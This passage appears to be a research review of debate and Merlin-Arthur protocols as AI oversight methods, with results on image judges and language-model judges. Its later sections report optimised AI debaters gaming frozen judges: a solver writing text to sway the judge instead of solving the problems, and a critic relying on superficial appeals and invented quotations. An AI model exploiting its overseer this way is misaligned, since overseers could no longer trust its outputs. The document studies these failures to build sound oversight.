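Wäldchen and colleagues wanted to infer from completeness and soundness whether Merlin's views are informative in themselves. The precision of a view chosen for an image is the share of all images containing the same pixels with the same values that belong to that image's class. Average precision, Pr(*M*), is the mean of this share over all images, using the view Merlin chose for each. With two balanced classes, a view with 50% precision gives no evidence about the class, and one with 100% precision determines it. The measure counts every image that contains the view, whether or not Merlin would choose that view for it, so a code cannot raise it.

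Their main theorem, for two classes, is

$$\Pr(M) \;\ge\; 1-\epsilon_c-\frac{r}{1-\epsilon_c+r/B}, \qquad \text{where } r=\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s}{\alpha}$$

- ε<sub>*c*</sub> is the completeness error, the share of inputs on which Merlin fails to get the right answer, in whichever class is worse.
- ε<sub>*s*</sub> is the soundness error, the share on which Morgana gets a wrong class accepted, again in the worse class.
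- *B* is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller, so it is 1 when they are balanced.
- α is Morgana's relative success rate. Among inputs that contain one of Merlin's winning views for a class, it compares how often Morgana wins with that class when it is false with how often Merlin wins when it is true.
- κ is the asymmetric feature correlation, which measures how far a set of features can crowd into a few inputs of one class while spreading over many inputs of the other.

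The proof starts from all the views that Merlin uses successfully for class A. At least 1 − ε<sub>*c*</sub> of the inputs in class A contain at least one of these views. Any input in class B that contains one gives Morgana a chance to fool Arthur. If she never missed such a chance, at most ε<sub>*s*</sub> of the inputs in class B could contain one, and α allows for the chances she misses. Merlin's views as a group are therefore much more common in class A, and the factor κ is used to derive a similar result for the average view.

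With balanced classes and both error rates at 5%, the bound guarantees a precision of 90% if κ and α are both 1. If κ is 6 instead, it guarantees only 71%. If κ is 1 but Morgana is only a tenth as successful as Merlin, it guarantees 60%. Once κ/α exceeds about 15, the guaranteed precision falls below 50%. The error rates and class balance are easy to measure, but the bound's usefulness depends on κ and α, which researchers mostly have to assume.

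### Testing the bound on digits and census records

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the bound on pairs of MNIST digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. The views were small enough that other images in the dataset contained the same pixels, so the researchers could estimate precision directly. In one example, 13 images shared the view Merlin chose for a 4, and all of them were 4s. The researchers assumed that κ and α were modest constants, and over ten training runs the bound always stayed below the measured precision. It was close to the measured precision for large masks but well below it for very small ones. This supports the assumption about κ and α for two-way choices between simple digits, where large values of κ would have been unlikely anyway.

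They also trained a judge on five digits with and without Morgana. Without her, the error rate stayed low even with tiny masks, although the views were then nearly uninformative. Training with her kept the views informative, but the judge made more mistakes on small masks. Some of the accuracy of a judge trained only with a helper is therefore not justified by the information in the views.

In an experiment on census records, Arthur's task was to accept men and reject women, a crude model of a discriminatory employer. Merlin could show him one entry from each record but incurred a penalty β for showing the person's sex. Without Morgana, a penalty of 3.5 was enough to make Merlin hide it. He instead showed the education entry for men and the working-hours entry for women, and Arthur learned to infer sex from which entry he was shown.

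Morgana can send that code for anyone, since every record has both entries. When Wäldchen and colleagues set γ to 0.67 and required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to showing the sex entry despite the same penalty. At a penalty of 10 he hid it again, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 0.45.

This result depended on leaving out two entries, relationship and marital status, which are closely tied to sex ("husband", for example). When they were included, Merlin hid the sex entry and still got 71% accuracy, mostly by showing relationship. That entry is real evidence about a person's sex, so Merlin was no longer using a code. A selector can therefore still use a real connection that an overseer would object to, even though adversarial training stops it from inventing one.

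The fall to 0.45 occurred partly because soundness makes a judge reject weak honest evidence as well as codes. In a related test, an ordinary network that saw every entry except sex guessed sex correctly 75% of the time, mainly from education and working hours. The record therefore contained real clues, but each was too weak to convince a sceptical Arthur by itself.

### When the adversary is too weak

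Wäldchen and colleagues explain κ with a toy dataset of 14 images, which contain six different fish and six different fruits. Class A has six images with one fish each and a seventh with all six fruits. Class B has six images with one fruit each and a seventh with all six fish. Each fish appears in exactly one image of each class, so no particular fish is evidence for either class.

Merlin can nevertheless show a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, and Arthur can accept both. This strategy fails only on the two crowded images, where Morgana has something suitable to show and Merlin does not. Both error rates are therefore 1/7, but the precision of Merlin's views is only 50%. If κ were 1, the bound would be 71%, which is higher than the actual precision. But κ is 6, because class A has six fish spread over six images while class B has six in a single image. The bound is then 1 − 1/7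 − 1/2, or about 36%.

Nobody has a practical way to calculate κ for a real dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues prove only that κ cannot exceed the number of different possible views of a single input. With four visible cells out of 36, that limit is 58,905, far too high for the bound to be useful. They conjecture that where a large κ is hard to find, it will also be hard for Merlin to exploit.

An overseer has less reason to worry about κ than an interpretability researcher does. In the fish example, Arthur is right on 12 of the 14 images when Merlin chooses the view, and Morgana can fool him on only two. He is a fairly reliable judge, even though nobody could explain his verdict by pointing to a particular fish.

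A small α is much more dangerous, because the measured soundness error is then too low. If every image has one misleading view among 58,905, a Morgana that tries 300 at random finds it about 0.5% of the time. The judge then appears 99.5% sound, although a full search would fool it on every image. Letting Morgana search every view, as the agents did in the study with 36 cells, fixes this for an image this small. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that a full search is also feasible for census records with 14 entries, which allow 3,432 sets of seven.

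With larger inputs, even a Morgana who uses the same methods as Merlin may have a harder task. In one example, each image in class A has only *k* nonzero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed number *s*, and has a counterpart in class B that contains the same pixels among many others. Merlin shows all *k* nonzero pixels for class A and any *k* + 1 of them for class B, so Arthur can always classify correctly by checking the sum or the count. To fool him on an image from class B, Morgana must find *k* pixels that add up to *s*. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Arthur therefore appears sound against a Morgana who cannot solve it, even though one who can would fool him.

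The adversary can also weaken as the judge improves. When Morgana was a network, its training tended to diverge once Arthur became hard to fool, and it needed time to recover if Arthur later developed a new weakness. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore also tried a search algorithm that starts afresh on every image. A high soundness score is more convincing when measured with a new and stronger adversary than the one used in training. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest something similar for auditing hiring software, where the auditor brings a separate Morgana that has to be at least as capable as the company's Merlin. This condition is hard to meet for a judge meant to oversee systems more capable than any available adversary.

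### Why the guarantee does not carry over to debate

Arthur rules on each view separately, but a debate judge sees both sides' evidence before ruling. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example in which this difference breaks their guarantee. The example can be pictured on a clock face, where each input is a pair of neighbouring hours, such as 3 and 4. The pair belongs to class A if its earlier hour is odd and to class B if that hour is even, and 12 counts as earlier than 1. Each selector can show one hour.

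No single hour is informative. Hour 4, for example, belongs to the pair 3–4 in class A and to the pair 4–5 in class B. But if Merlin always shows the earlier hour, Morgana can never fool Arthur. If she shows the later hour, Arthur has the whole pair and knows the class. If she repeats Merlin's hour or shows nothing, Arthur correctly assumes that the hour he sees is the earlier one and again knows the class.

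If Arthur judges one view at a time, the same strategy fails. Given the pair 3–4, Morgana shows the 4, and Arthur takes the pair to be 4–5. The best strategy for single views leaves both error rates at one in three. In the debate, both error rates are zero, but the precision of Merlin's views is 50%. A debate can therefore be perfectly complete and sound without either side showing anything informative by itself. Proving a similar bound for debate would require further restrictions on the judge or the data.

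This is a clear failure for interpretability, because a person who sees that Merlin showed a 3 learns nothing about why the answer is A. The example is mostly encouraging for oversight, because the judge's verdicts are always right, even against a perfect liar, and are more accurate than they could be if he saw each side's evidence separately.

But they are right only because an honest debater is always present and follows the convention. In a consultancy, a liar with the pair 3–4 could show the 4 and win. Arthur and Merlin also learned their convention from examples with known answers, and it might not extend to new kinds of questions. Unlike the image of a boat, an agreement about which hour to show cannot convince a judge who has never met the selector. An overseer who relies on such a judge should measure how often liars win in full debates, including debates against honest opponents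 who did not train with the judge.

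## Training the judge on the debates it will judge

An on-policy judge trains on the views that agents choose against its current version, with the true answer as the label. In the second half of the 36-cell image study, the experimenters trained 13 such judges for each dataset to find out whether debate still has an advantage over consultancy once the judge has adapted to how agents pick evidence.

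### One step of training

In a consultancy about a picture of a 5, the consultant draws 1,296 random four-cell views, runs the current judge on all of them, and looks for the view and class with the highest score. If one view gets 97% for 8, the consultant claims 8 and shows that view. The judge then takes one gradient step, a small change to its weights that raises the probability it gives to 5 on that view. On the next image, the consultant searches against the changed judge. In practice, each step covers a batch of 128 images, and ten passes through the MNIST training set take about 4,700 steps.

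Two-turn and four-turn debates both use 1,296 judge evaluations. With two turns, the first debater considers 36 random pairs of cells and the opponent considers 36 replies to each (36²). With four turns, each debater considers six random cells per turn (6⁴).

Write *z<sub>θ</sub>*(*x*) for everything the judge receives on image *x* when the agents play their best against a judge with weights θ. Training minimises

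$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid z_\theta(x))\big]$$

The random-mask judge had almost the same objective, but θ affected only its answer, whereas in this setup θ also affects which view the judge is given. The setup discourages the codes that helpful selectors invent, because a consultant would send the code for 8 on any digit where doing so raised its score, and the judge would learn to ignore the code.

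### Whether training can go in circles

The experimenters expected training not to cycle. Each gradient step treats the chosen view as fixed, even though a change in the judge's weights could change which view the agents choose. But the agents choose the best of a finite list of options, and a tiny change in the weights almost never changes which option is best. The step therefore follows the gradient of the whole objective, except where two options tie exactly. The agents have no weights of their own, so the judge is the only learner and training is ordinary gradient descent on a single function.

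This rules out one cause of cycling, but the function can jump at the ties. Suppose 5s and 8s are equally common, and the only view an 8 offers is *u*. A 5 also offers *u*, along with an honest view on which the judge always gives 5 a 70% probability. As long as the judge gives 8 less than 70% on *u*, the consultant shows the honest view for every 5, and all verdicts are right. The judge then sees *u* only with 8s, so it raises its probability of 8 on *u*. Once that probability passes 70%, the consultant shows *u* for every 5 and claims it is an 8, so the judge lowers the probability again. The best judge gives 8 just under 70% on *u*, but training with small steps keeps crossing 70%, and the lie works on about three steps in seven.

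With thousands of different images, the ties fall in different places, so the jumps mostly smooth out. The experimenters also shrank the steps as training went on, and they report no stability problems. But any small change in the weights changes the agents' choice on a few images, and the gradient step leaves this effect out. Training may therefore settle on a judge that does well with the views it currently gets but isn't the best judge for the game.

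When the debaters are trained networks, both they and the judge are learning. Irving and colleagues described a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, so whichever one starts lying again first wins. Agents that run a new search on every image avoid this forgetting because they keep nothing from earlier debates.

*An AI alignment research agenda based on asymmetric debate*, which contains an early version of the 36-cell game, reports a small test of the problem with two networks learning tic-tac-toe. Training each network against the other's latest version was unstable and produced the worst play. The networks played best when each trained against the strongest of four randomly chosen saved versions of its opponent. A judge that learned alongside two such networks would be a third player whose behavior kept changing during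 training.

### Judges that see only the cells

The experimenters trained one judge for consultancy and twelve for debates, which varied in length and in what the opponent was trying to do:

- **Critic only.** The opponent lowers the judge's score for the claimed class, as in the experiments with a frozen judge.
- **Early rival claim.** The opponent names a class of its own straight after the first debater does, and the payoff is the difference between the judge's scores for the two classes.
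- **Late rival claim.** The payoff is the same, but the opponent names its class only after all four cells are visible.

Under the last two rules, the opponent has to offer an answer as well as attack one. The experimenters worried that criticism would otherwise be too easy and would leave the judge underconfident in true claims. The opponent may name the same class as the first debater.

Each debate judge received the cells in separate input layers, so it could tell who had shown what. For comparison, the experimenters trained a second judge for every kind of debate and shuffled the layers. These are the percentages on MNIST when the judge does not see any claims:

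| Protocol | Judge accuracy | Judge accuracy, shuffled | Selection accuracy | Selection accuracy, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8 | – | 95.8 | – |
| Critic only, 2 turns | 92.3 | 87.0 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
| Critic only, 4 turns | 85.2 | 73.7 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| Early rival claim, 2 turns | 58.4 | 57.9 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Early rival claim, 4 turns | 58.6 | 57.8 | 88.6 | 88.2 |
| Late rival claim, 2 turns | 87.8 | 86.8 | 88.1 | 92.1 |
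| Late rival claim, 4 turns | 81.4 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 86.4 |

Consultancy did better than every debate on both measures. Knowing who showed each cell made the judge more accurate, by 5 points in the two-turn debate with a critic and by more than 11 in the four-turn one. The experimenters acknowledge that the judge, which cannot see the first debater's claim, may be guessing it from the cells that debater picks to support it. The gain is therefore not clear evidence that the judge weighs attack against defence. The agents' own answers did not get reliably better, and selection accuracy was higher with the shuffled judge in four of the six debates.

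Early rival claims made the evidence much worse. Their judges ended up slightly below the 60.6% that the frozen judge managed on random views, even though the first debater's claims were still true about nine times in ten. When the first debater names a class that no rival would beat, the opponent's best move is to name it too. The two scores are then identical, so the payoff is zero whatever the judge sees, and neither agent has a reason to prefer one cell to another. The threat of an attack kept the claims mostly true, but the judge got cells that were close to random.

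Irving and colleagues let both agents give the same answer so that neither would have to lie. Their proposal avoids this collapse because the judge rewards whichever agent said the most useful true thing, and agents who agree can still compete on that, whereas the payoff in the image game compares only the two classes. The image game's experimenters would still allow shared answers, since nobody has a reliable way to tell whether two free-form answers differ. They instead recommend making rival claims late, so that the opponent can't cancel the payoff in advance. The case for this rule is weak so far. It avoids the collapse, but so does a plain critic, and with two turns the critic's judge was 4.5 points more accurate.

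### Judges that also see the claim

In the complexity argument, the judge checks an agent's solution against the evidence the agent offers for it. The experimenters therefore trained another set of judges that received the claimed classes as well as the cells. On MNIST, the consultancy judge was right 94.4% of the time and the two-turn debate judges between 93.3% and 94.1%. On whitened FashionMNIST, consultancy reached 75.5% and two-turn debate between 75.3% and 76.1%. Four-turn debate did worse, at 88% to 89% on MNIST and 65% to 68% on whitened FashionMNIST.

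In all these runs, the judge's accuracy and the first agent's differed by at most 0.13 points, apparently because the judge had learned to adopt whatever class the agent claimed. The judge's scores still controlled what the agent would claim, which they could not have done if the judge had scored all claims equally. An agent picks the claim and view with the highest score, so if a false claim wins on some kind of view, the next gradient step lowers the score for that combination.

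In a follow-up on whitened FashionMNIST, the consultancy judge gave the claimed class an average probability of 77.8%, and 76.6% of the claims were true. Training had therefore made its average confidence almost exactly right for views picked to persuade it. With four cells and a small network, it could not tell the remaining false claims from true ones.

About a quarter of the consultant's claims on whitened FashionMNIST were false, while a network that sees the whole image gets 97% right, so an opponent had plenty of room to help. Yet no debate clearly beat consultancy. Debate's two best results were a lead of 0.8 points in selection accuracy for early rival claims on whitened FashionMNIST and a lead of 1.1 points in a CIFAR-10 follow-up where both protocols searched 144 views. The experimenters estimate that the CIFAR-10 lead is not statistically significant.

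Shuffling the cells also made little difference to these judges, which fits the suspicion that the earlier benefit came from inferring the claim. However, the comparison is confounded because the judges that see claims have a narrower network with extra layers for combining the claim with the image. Showing the judge the claims can also hide the fact that the cells are uninformative. Under early rival claims, the payoff is still zero whenever the agents agree, so the cells may be as uninformative as before, but the judge scores 94.0% on MNIST by relying on the claim.

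The experimenters also gave the agents a crude way to argue. Real arguments can pass on some of a debater's reasoning to a judge with too little computing power to work it out. Here, an agent attached one bit, a 0 or a 1, to each cell it revealed, and the bits meant only what the judge learned to read into them. Accuracy hardly changed in any protocol. In the debates, 70% to 87% of the information in the first debater's bits repeated its claim, which the judge could already see. Either four bits could not add anything useful, or the agents and judge did not learn to use them during training.

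### A judge that only marks claims right or wrong

In another design, the experimenters trained judges to give a single number, the probability that the first agent's claim was correct, and the agents played to raise or lower it. Selection accuracy fell to between 9.8% and 10.3% for ten of the 13 judges, which is what random claims would score. The best of the other three reached 20.4%. The judge's training loss kept falling throughout.

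The loss itself probably explains much of this. If claims are true one time in ten and the judge always answers 10%, its average loss is 0.33. If claims are true three times in four and the judge always answers 75%, its loss is 0.56. The judge looks better in the first case because worthless claims are easier to predict. A judge that has to name the true class does not have this problem. Its loss is 2.30 when claims are random and it has no other information. When the claimed class is right three times in four, and the judge gives it 75% and splits the rest evenly among the other classes, its loss is 1.11.

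The experimenters conclude that a judge should train on exactly the quantity the protocol is meant to produce, which here is a probability for each possible answer. This is easy with ten classes but awkward for a competition problem whose answer can be any of a thousand integers, and the experimenters have no settled solution for free-form questions. One idea is to ask the judge for the probability that each debater's answer is correct and reward it for getting the final answer right.

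### Before and after training

Training the judge did most for consultancy. These are the selection accuracies with exact search against the frozen judge and with sampled search against trained judges that see the claim, using the critic-only rule for debate:

| | MNIST, frozen | MNIST, trained | Whitened FashionMNIST, frozen | Whitened FashionMNIST, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 90.4 | 94.4 | 50.6 | 75.5 |
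| Two-turn debate | 95.3 | 93.4 | 73.3 | 75.4 |
| Four-turn debate | 95.3 | 88.9 | 73.6 | 65.5 |

Debate's large lead on whitened FashionMNIST disappeared because consultancy caught up. This supports the view that the opponent acts as a regularizer, since a judge that has learned about exploitative views needs regularization less.

The runs in the table differ in more than whether the judge was frozen or trained. Against the frozen judge, the agents tested every view. In the trained runs, they tested 1,296, which is 2.2% of the possible views in consultancy and 0.4% of the possible two-turn games. If only one view of an image would win a false claim, the consultant would find it in about 2% of searches. Part of the 25-point rise on whitened FashionMNIST could therefore come from facing a weaker consultant. The change of architecture could also have contributed to that rise. It can't explain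 the rise in consultancy from 90.4% to 95.8% with the MNIST judge that sees only cells, because that judge has the same network as the frozen one. *An AI alignment research agenda based on asymmetric debate* reports 89.8% for another frozen judge in the same MNIST game, so this rise is much larger than the difference between the two frozen judges.

The follow-up runs make it less likely that weak search explains everything. On whitened FashionMNIST, the consultant's claims were true 73.6% of the time when it searched 324 views and 76.6% when it searched 1,296. On CIFAR-10, they were true 44.9% of the time with 144 views and 47.0% with 1,296. Searching harder made these consultants more truthful, whereas it had made consultants less truthful against the frozen judge. But each judge faced a search as strong as the one it had trained with. The experimenters report no test of a trained judge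 against all 58,905 views, or of the frozen judge against a sample of 1,296. Either test would have helped to separate the effect of training the judge from the effect of weakening the search.

Sampling may also explain the poor results of four-turn debate, for which the experimenters found no clear explanation, since debaters chose from only six random cells at each turn. With exact search, the two debate lengths scored within about 0.3 points of each other on every dataset. The difference in input format does not explain the poor results, because shuffled judges receive four separate cells at both lengths and show a similar gap between them.

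Training the judge also changes how averaging compares with the other methods. With a frozen judge, averaging had roughly matched debate and beaten consultancy. With a trained judge, it scored twelve points below consultancy in the follow-up on whitened FashionMNIST, while on CIFAR-10 the difference was less than one point. Selected evidence can thus be much more useful than random evidence, at least on some images, if the judge has been trained to use it.

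### The dispute over fixed and trained judges

In 2018, Irving and colleagues called joint training of judge and agents "particularly bad as a test of debate", because debate is meant to work without true answers. Kenton and colleagues kept true answers out of their 2026 training runs for a similar reason. They argue that developers who had such answers would train on them directly instead of using a judge. Their frozen judge represents a previous-generation model that oversees its successor. The agenda on asymmetric debate accepts the same limit and concludes that overseers can retrain a judge only on tasks with checkable answers, though this retraining might itself cause instabilities.

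The image experimenters agree that their loop is not a realistic way to oversee AI, because real judging depends on people, or on models that imitate them, and training can improve those judges only so far. They defend the loop as a better test of the theory. The complexity argument assumes a judge that makes no mistakes, so if debate beats consultancy in front of a random-mask judge, the opponent may only be stopping the other debater from exploiting the judge's mistakes. If training the judge removes those exploits, any advantage debate still has is better evidence for the theory. In their experiments, hardly any advantage remained after this training.

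Both arguments are sound, but they address different questions. An overseer who has no true answers has to use a flawed judge and needs to know which protocol works best with it. A frozen-judge experiment measures that, and blocking exploits helps this overseer even if it is the "wrong" reason for debate to work. However, the result depends on the errors of one particular judge, and a small network's errors on four-cell views are a poor guide to those of a person or a language model.

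Training the judge gives a fairer test of whether an opponent adds anything that better judging could not. A negative result still applies only to this task. The opponent took up two of the four cells the judge saw, the networks were small, and pictures of digits and clothes may contain no evidence that is convincing only once it has survived an attack. The experimenters suspect that arguments help most when the judge has the evidence but lacks the computing power to work through it, whereas their game tests a judge that has the computing power but lacks the evidence.

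The two designs are also more similar than the dispute suggests. Irving and colleagues' judge trained on labelled digits too, but before the games and on random pixels. Both kinds of judge then ruled on test images they had not trained on. The 2018 objection matters most when the questions under debate differ from every question with a known answer, because a judge trained on labelled debates may then be off distribution again.

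Neither design tests whether debaters can learn what the judge will accept, because agents in both could consult the judge network at will. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that most theory also assumes such access. In its model, the debaters do not know the judge's standard and receive one verdict per question. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues construct problems that opposed debaters can never learn but cooperating ones can learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

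Wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes in this model than wrong labels do in ordinary online learning, where a learner predicts labels one at a time. There, *k* wrong labels need add only about *k* mistakes plus a smaller term. Lechner and colleagues prove that for any constant *d* above 1, some debate problems result in *d* mistakes with a faultless judge but a number proportional to *d* × *k* when *k* verdicts are wrong. These are worst cases, and real tasks may be easier, but debaters could still be wrong many times more often than their judge, even if it has been retrained until it rarely errs.

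## Frozen language-model judges facing optimised debaters

Developers train a language-model judge on ordinary text and then tune it to answer questions. They don't train it on random views, so it has no accuracy on random evidence to compare with its accuracy in a debate. Debaters can still mislead it, in ways that depend on what it can read. If the debate is about a story that the judge can't see, each debater picks a few quotations, and leaving out a passage works much like leaving out a pixel. If the debate is about a mathematics problem or a piece of code, the judge can read the whole problem and the whole solution, so a dishonest debater has to find wording that makes the judge misread them.

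### Quotations from a story the judge cannot read

The main experiments with quotations used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, and the judge chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Michael and colleagues recruited people for every role, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, and the judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Language-model judges were right 76% of the time in debate, 54% in consultancy and 48% with no help, while human judges scored 88%, 78% and 60%.

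Only some of the human judges were frozen. Michael and colleagues told their judges the right answer after every debate, so the judges could adjust to the debaters' habits, whereas Khan and colleagues gave no feedback after the initial training. Debate led consultancy by ten points in both experiments, although the debaters were people in the first and models in the second.

Judges of human debates saw an average of 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% for judges of human consultancies, but were right more often. The choice of passages therefore seems to matter more than the amount of text. In 52% of the roughly 25 failed consultancies, the judge could not get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence. In debates, the most common cause of error (46%) was that the honest debater failed to use important evidence, a mistake better debaters could avoid.

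Khan and colleagues came closest to testing selection separately from argument. They compared experts who could only quote, only argue, or do both. In both debate and consultancy, judges did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone. A liar who can only quote must use passages the author really wrote, and most relevant passages presumably favour the true answer. A liar who can also argue can tell the judge what the passages mean.

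This is encouraging about selection, but the selector was weak. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 candidates for each turn with access to the story, then picked the most persuasive without it. The agents in the image study could test every view, but a story of average length contains about 27,000 different 250-character excerpts and more than three trillion sets of three. None of the three conditions used random quotations, so the comparison cannot show whether chosen quotations are better or worse than random ones. A test for quotation out of context would show some judges each quotation alone and others the same quotation with the sentences around it. The difference between their verdicts would measure how often an accurate quotation had misled judges.

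Khan and colleagues varied how persuasive the experts were by using best-of-*N* sampling, which picks the most persuasive of *N* candidates. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, and more persuasive consultants made it less accurate, as in the image experiments. Taking the majority vote from several runs of the same judge raised accuracy by four points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. Repeated votes can correct a judge's random errors, but they can't supply a passage that the consultant left out.

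Best-of-*N* also limits how far an expert can optimise its arguments for the judge. An argument that the model would write once in 1,000 attempts appears among 16 candidates at most 1.6% of the time, however well it persuades the judge. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because it changes the model's weights until the rare argument becomes common.

### A solver trained alone against its judge

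In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained debaters with reinforcement learning against a frozen judge that could read everything the debaters wrote for it. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school pupils. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. Alice, the solver, started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it.

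When Alice trained alone, her reward kept rising, but her accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob as a critic, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers gave a peak of 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Without true answers, nobody can see when a solo run has reached its peak, and stopping late hurts performance. They estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent. The comparison pools three solo runs and four debate runs, and only one run was trained on true answers.

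They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely its verdicts follow the truth:

$$\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions the judge accepts, and *c* and *d* are the numbers of correct and incorrect ones it rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 74 of those and 24 of the 25 incorrect ones. It is right 75% of the time, but its coefficient is only 0.08 because it barely distinguishes correct solutions from incorrect ones. The coefficient fell steadily when Alice trained alone and held up much longer when she trained with a critic.

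Without a critic, Alice learned to write text meant to influence the judge's decision instead of addressing the mathematics. One such habit appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, Alice did not show these habits late in training, though she still took shortcuts.

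The same trick worked on many problems. Kenton and colleagues trained one solver on true answers and another on the judge's votes, using only a fifth of the problems. On new problems, the first solver did much worse, while the second lost much less of its reward. They concluded that convincing a judge generalises more easily than doing mathematics. In the image experiments, agents searched for a misleading view of each image separately, but a language model can learn one weakness of its judge and exploit it across problems. Even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect the whole training run.

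Debate may be stable partly because each training step pushed Alice less hard towards whatever the judge rewards. The debate runs used a quarter of the solo runs' learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained her solutions. A solo run at the lower rate would show how much this matters. But slow learning alone would not explain why Alice's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through the debate runs. Matches between earlier and later versions of the players suggest that both had roughly stopped improving by then.

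Kenton and colleagues also told Alice to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction and she went back to solving the problems, apparently because that was the easier way to win. The reward therefore favoured correct answers at least at first, even without a critic. Later, exploiting the judge became an easier way to increase the reward than improving the mathematics.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

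Bob also exploited the judge. In preliminary runs with no limit on his visible output, Kenton and colleagues found that his critiques grew much longer, he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Bob reads Alice's solution before he writes, so he can fit his critique to it, while Alice has to write a solution that holds up against whatever critique he chooses. Limiting the text the judge could read to 50, 100 or 150 words restored the balance, though Bob's private reasoning remained unlimited.

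Khan and colleagues had needed a similar rule two years earlier because their language-model judges preferred longer arguments even when these were worse. They discarded any argument outside 70 to 150 words. A word limit stops debaters from exploiting this bias, but it also restricts honest critics, since some errors take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit current judges unless the rules restrict them.

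Bob's instructions made little difference to what he learned. One version told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws, but his reward was always the share of votes against Alice. He conceded often early in training and rarely by the end, whichever instructions he had.

Because of this change, an objection from Bob became weaker evidence that a solution was wrong. Suppose 70% of solutions are correct, and a critic objects to 80% of the wrong ones but only 10% of the correct ones. An objection then implies a 77% chance that the solution is wrong. If the critic learns to object every time, the chance is 30%, the same as before the critic spoke. A frozen judge that still treats an objection as a warning will reject too many correct solutions. It makes the same mistake as the judge in the ten-feature game, ignoring how the critic decides when to speak, even though nothing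 is hidden from it.

Kenton and colleagues can tolerate a dishonest Bob because they would deploy only Alice's first answer. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. In the image study's terms, they care about selection accuracy, not judge accuracy. They were still unhappy with Bob's critiques, which pointed out real mistakes but also relied on emphatic, superficial appeals to the judge.

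### When winning critiques are mostly false

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment in which a critic trained by reinforcement learning won with spurious objections. Solutions became more accurate during that training too, but the judge increasingly rejected correct ones.

A solver can improve under a judge that rejects most correct solutions, because training compares the rewards of different attempts. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, correct solutions still earn five times as much reward on average. The approach fails only when wrong solutions earn as much as correct ones, but the gap between the two acceptance rates is small if the judge rejects nearly everything.

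Task difficulty probably explains part of the difference between the experiments. In the concurrent experiment, the solver could already do most of the problems before training. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic rewarded for rejections has a real error to point out in only 5% of cases, compared with 30% when 70% of solutions are correct. It must win the rest with false objections. Kenton and colleagues chose harder problems, so that both the solver and the critic had something to learn.

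The critic in the other experiment could also write several hundred words per turn, and the main judge there was a much smaller model than the debaters. With a stronger judge, the same decline set in more slowly. The two experiments differ in task, judge and length limit, so we can't tell from them which of these matters most.

Kenton and colleagues tested judge strength more directly by weakening their own judge. They switched off its private reasoning and limited its written verdict to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. A solver trained without a critic exploited this judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped further, although the reply had not helped with the normal judge. With all three turns, training with the weakened judge produced a solver nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and a single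 critique did.

Against the weakened judge, Bob mostly bluffed and often invented quotations from Alice's solution. Software could catch the fake quotations with the check that Khan and colleagues used for quotations from stories. This check would be easy to add because the judge already has the whole solution, but it would not catch false claims about genuine passages.

Dishonesty did not explain all of Bob's difficulties. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used true answers to reward Bob either for classifying solutions correctly or for leading the judge to the correct verdict. Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well but was slow to learn to convince the judge. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes may have been too noisy to learn from. Either way, a frozen judge can limit debate by resisting true criticism as well as by accepting false criticism.

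### Whether the critic has to train

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) compares debate rules without training any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored every exchange. The researchers used these scores to calculate how the solver, the critic or both would behave under more or less selection.

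If *N* solutions are ranked from worst to best by the judge's score, drawing *n* of them with replacement and keeping the best gives the solution at rank *r* with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite is chosen 18% of the time when *n* is 10 and 33% when *n* is 20. This is mild pressure compared with a long training run, but on ten programming questions, stronger selection by the judge's score still made the chosen solutions more convincing and less often correct. On a set of grid puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 points.

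An ordinary critic improved accuracy on the programming questions and on formal proofs, where selection by the judge alone had also done badly. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Giving the solver extra thinking time instead of a debate worked less well on programming and puzzles but better on proofs. The main comparison covered only 28 questions, all chosen because Sonnet usually failed them.

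Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference on average. This seems to conflict with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which a frozen critic did no better than no critic. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver.

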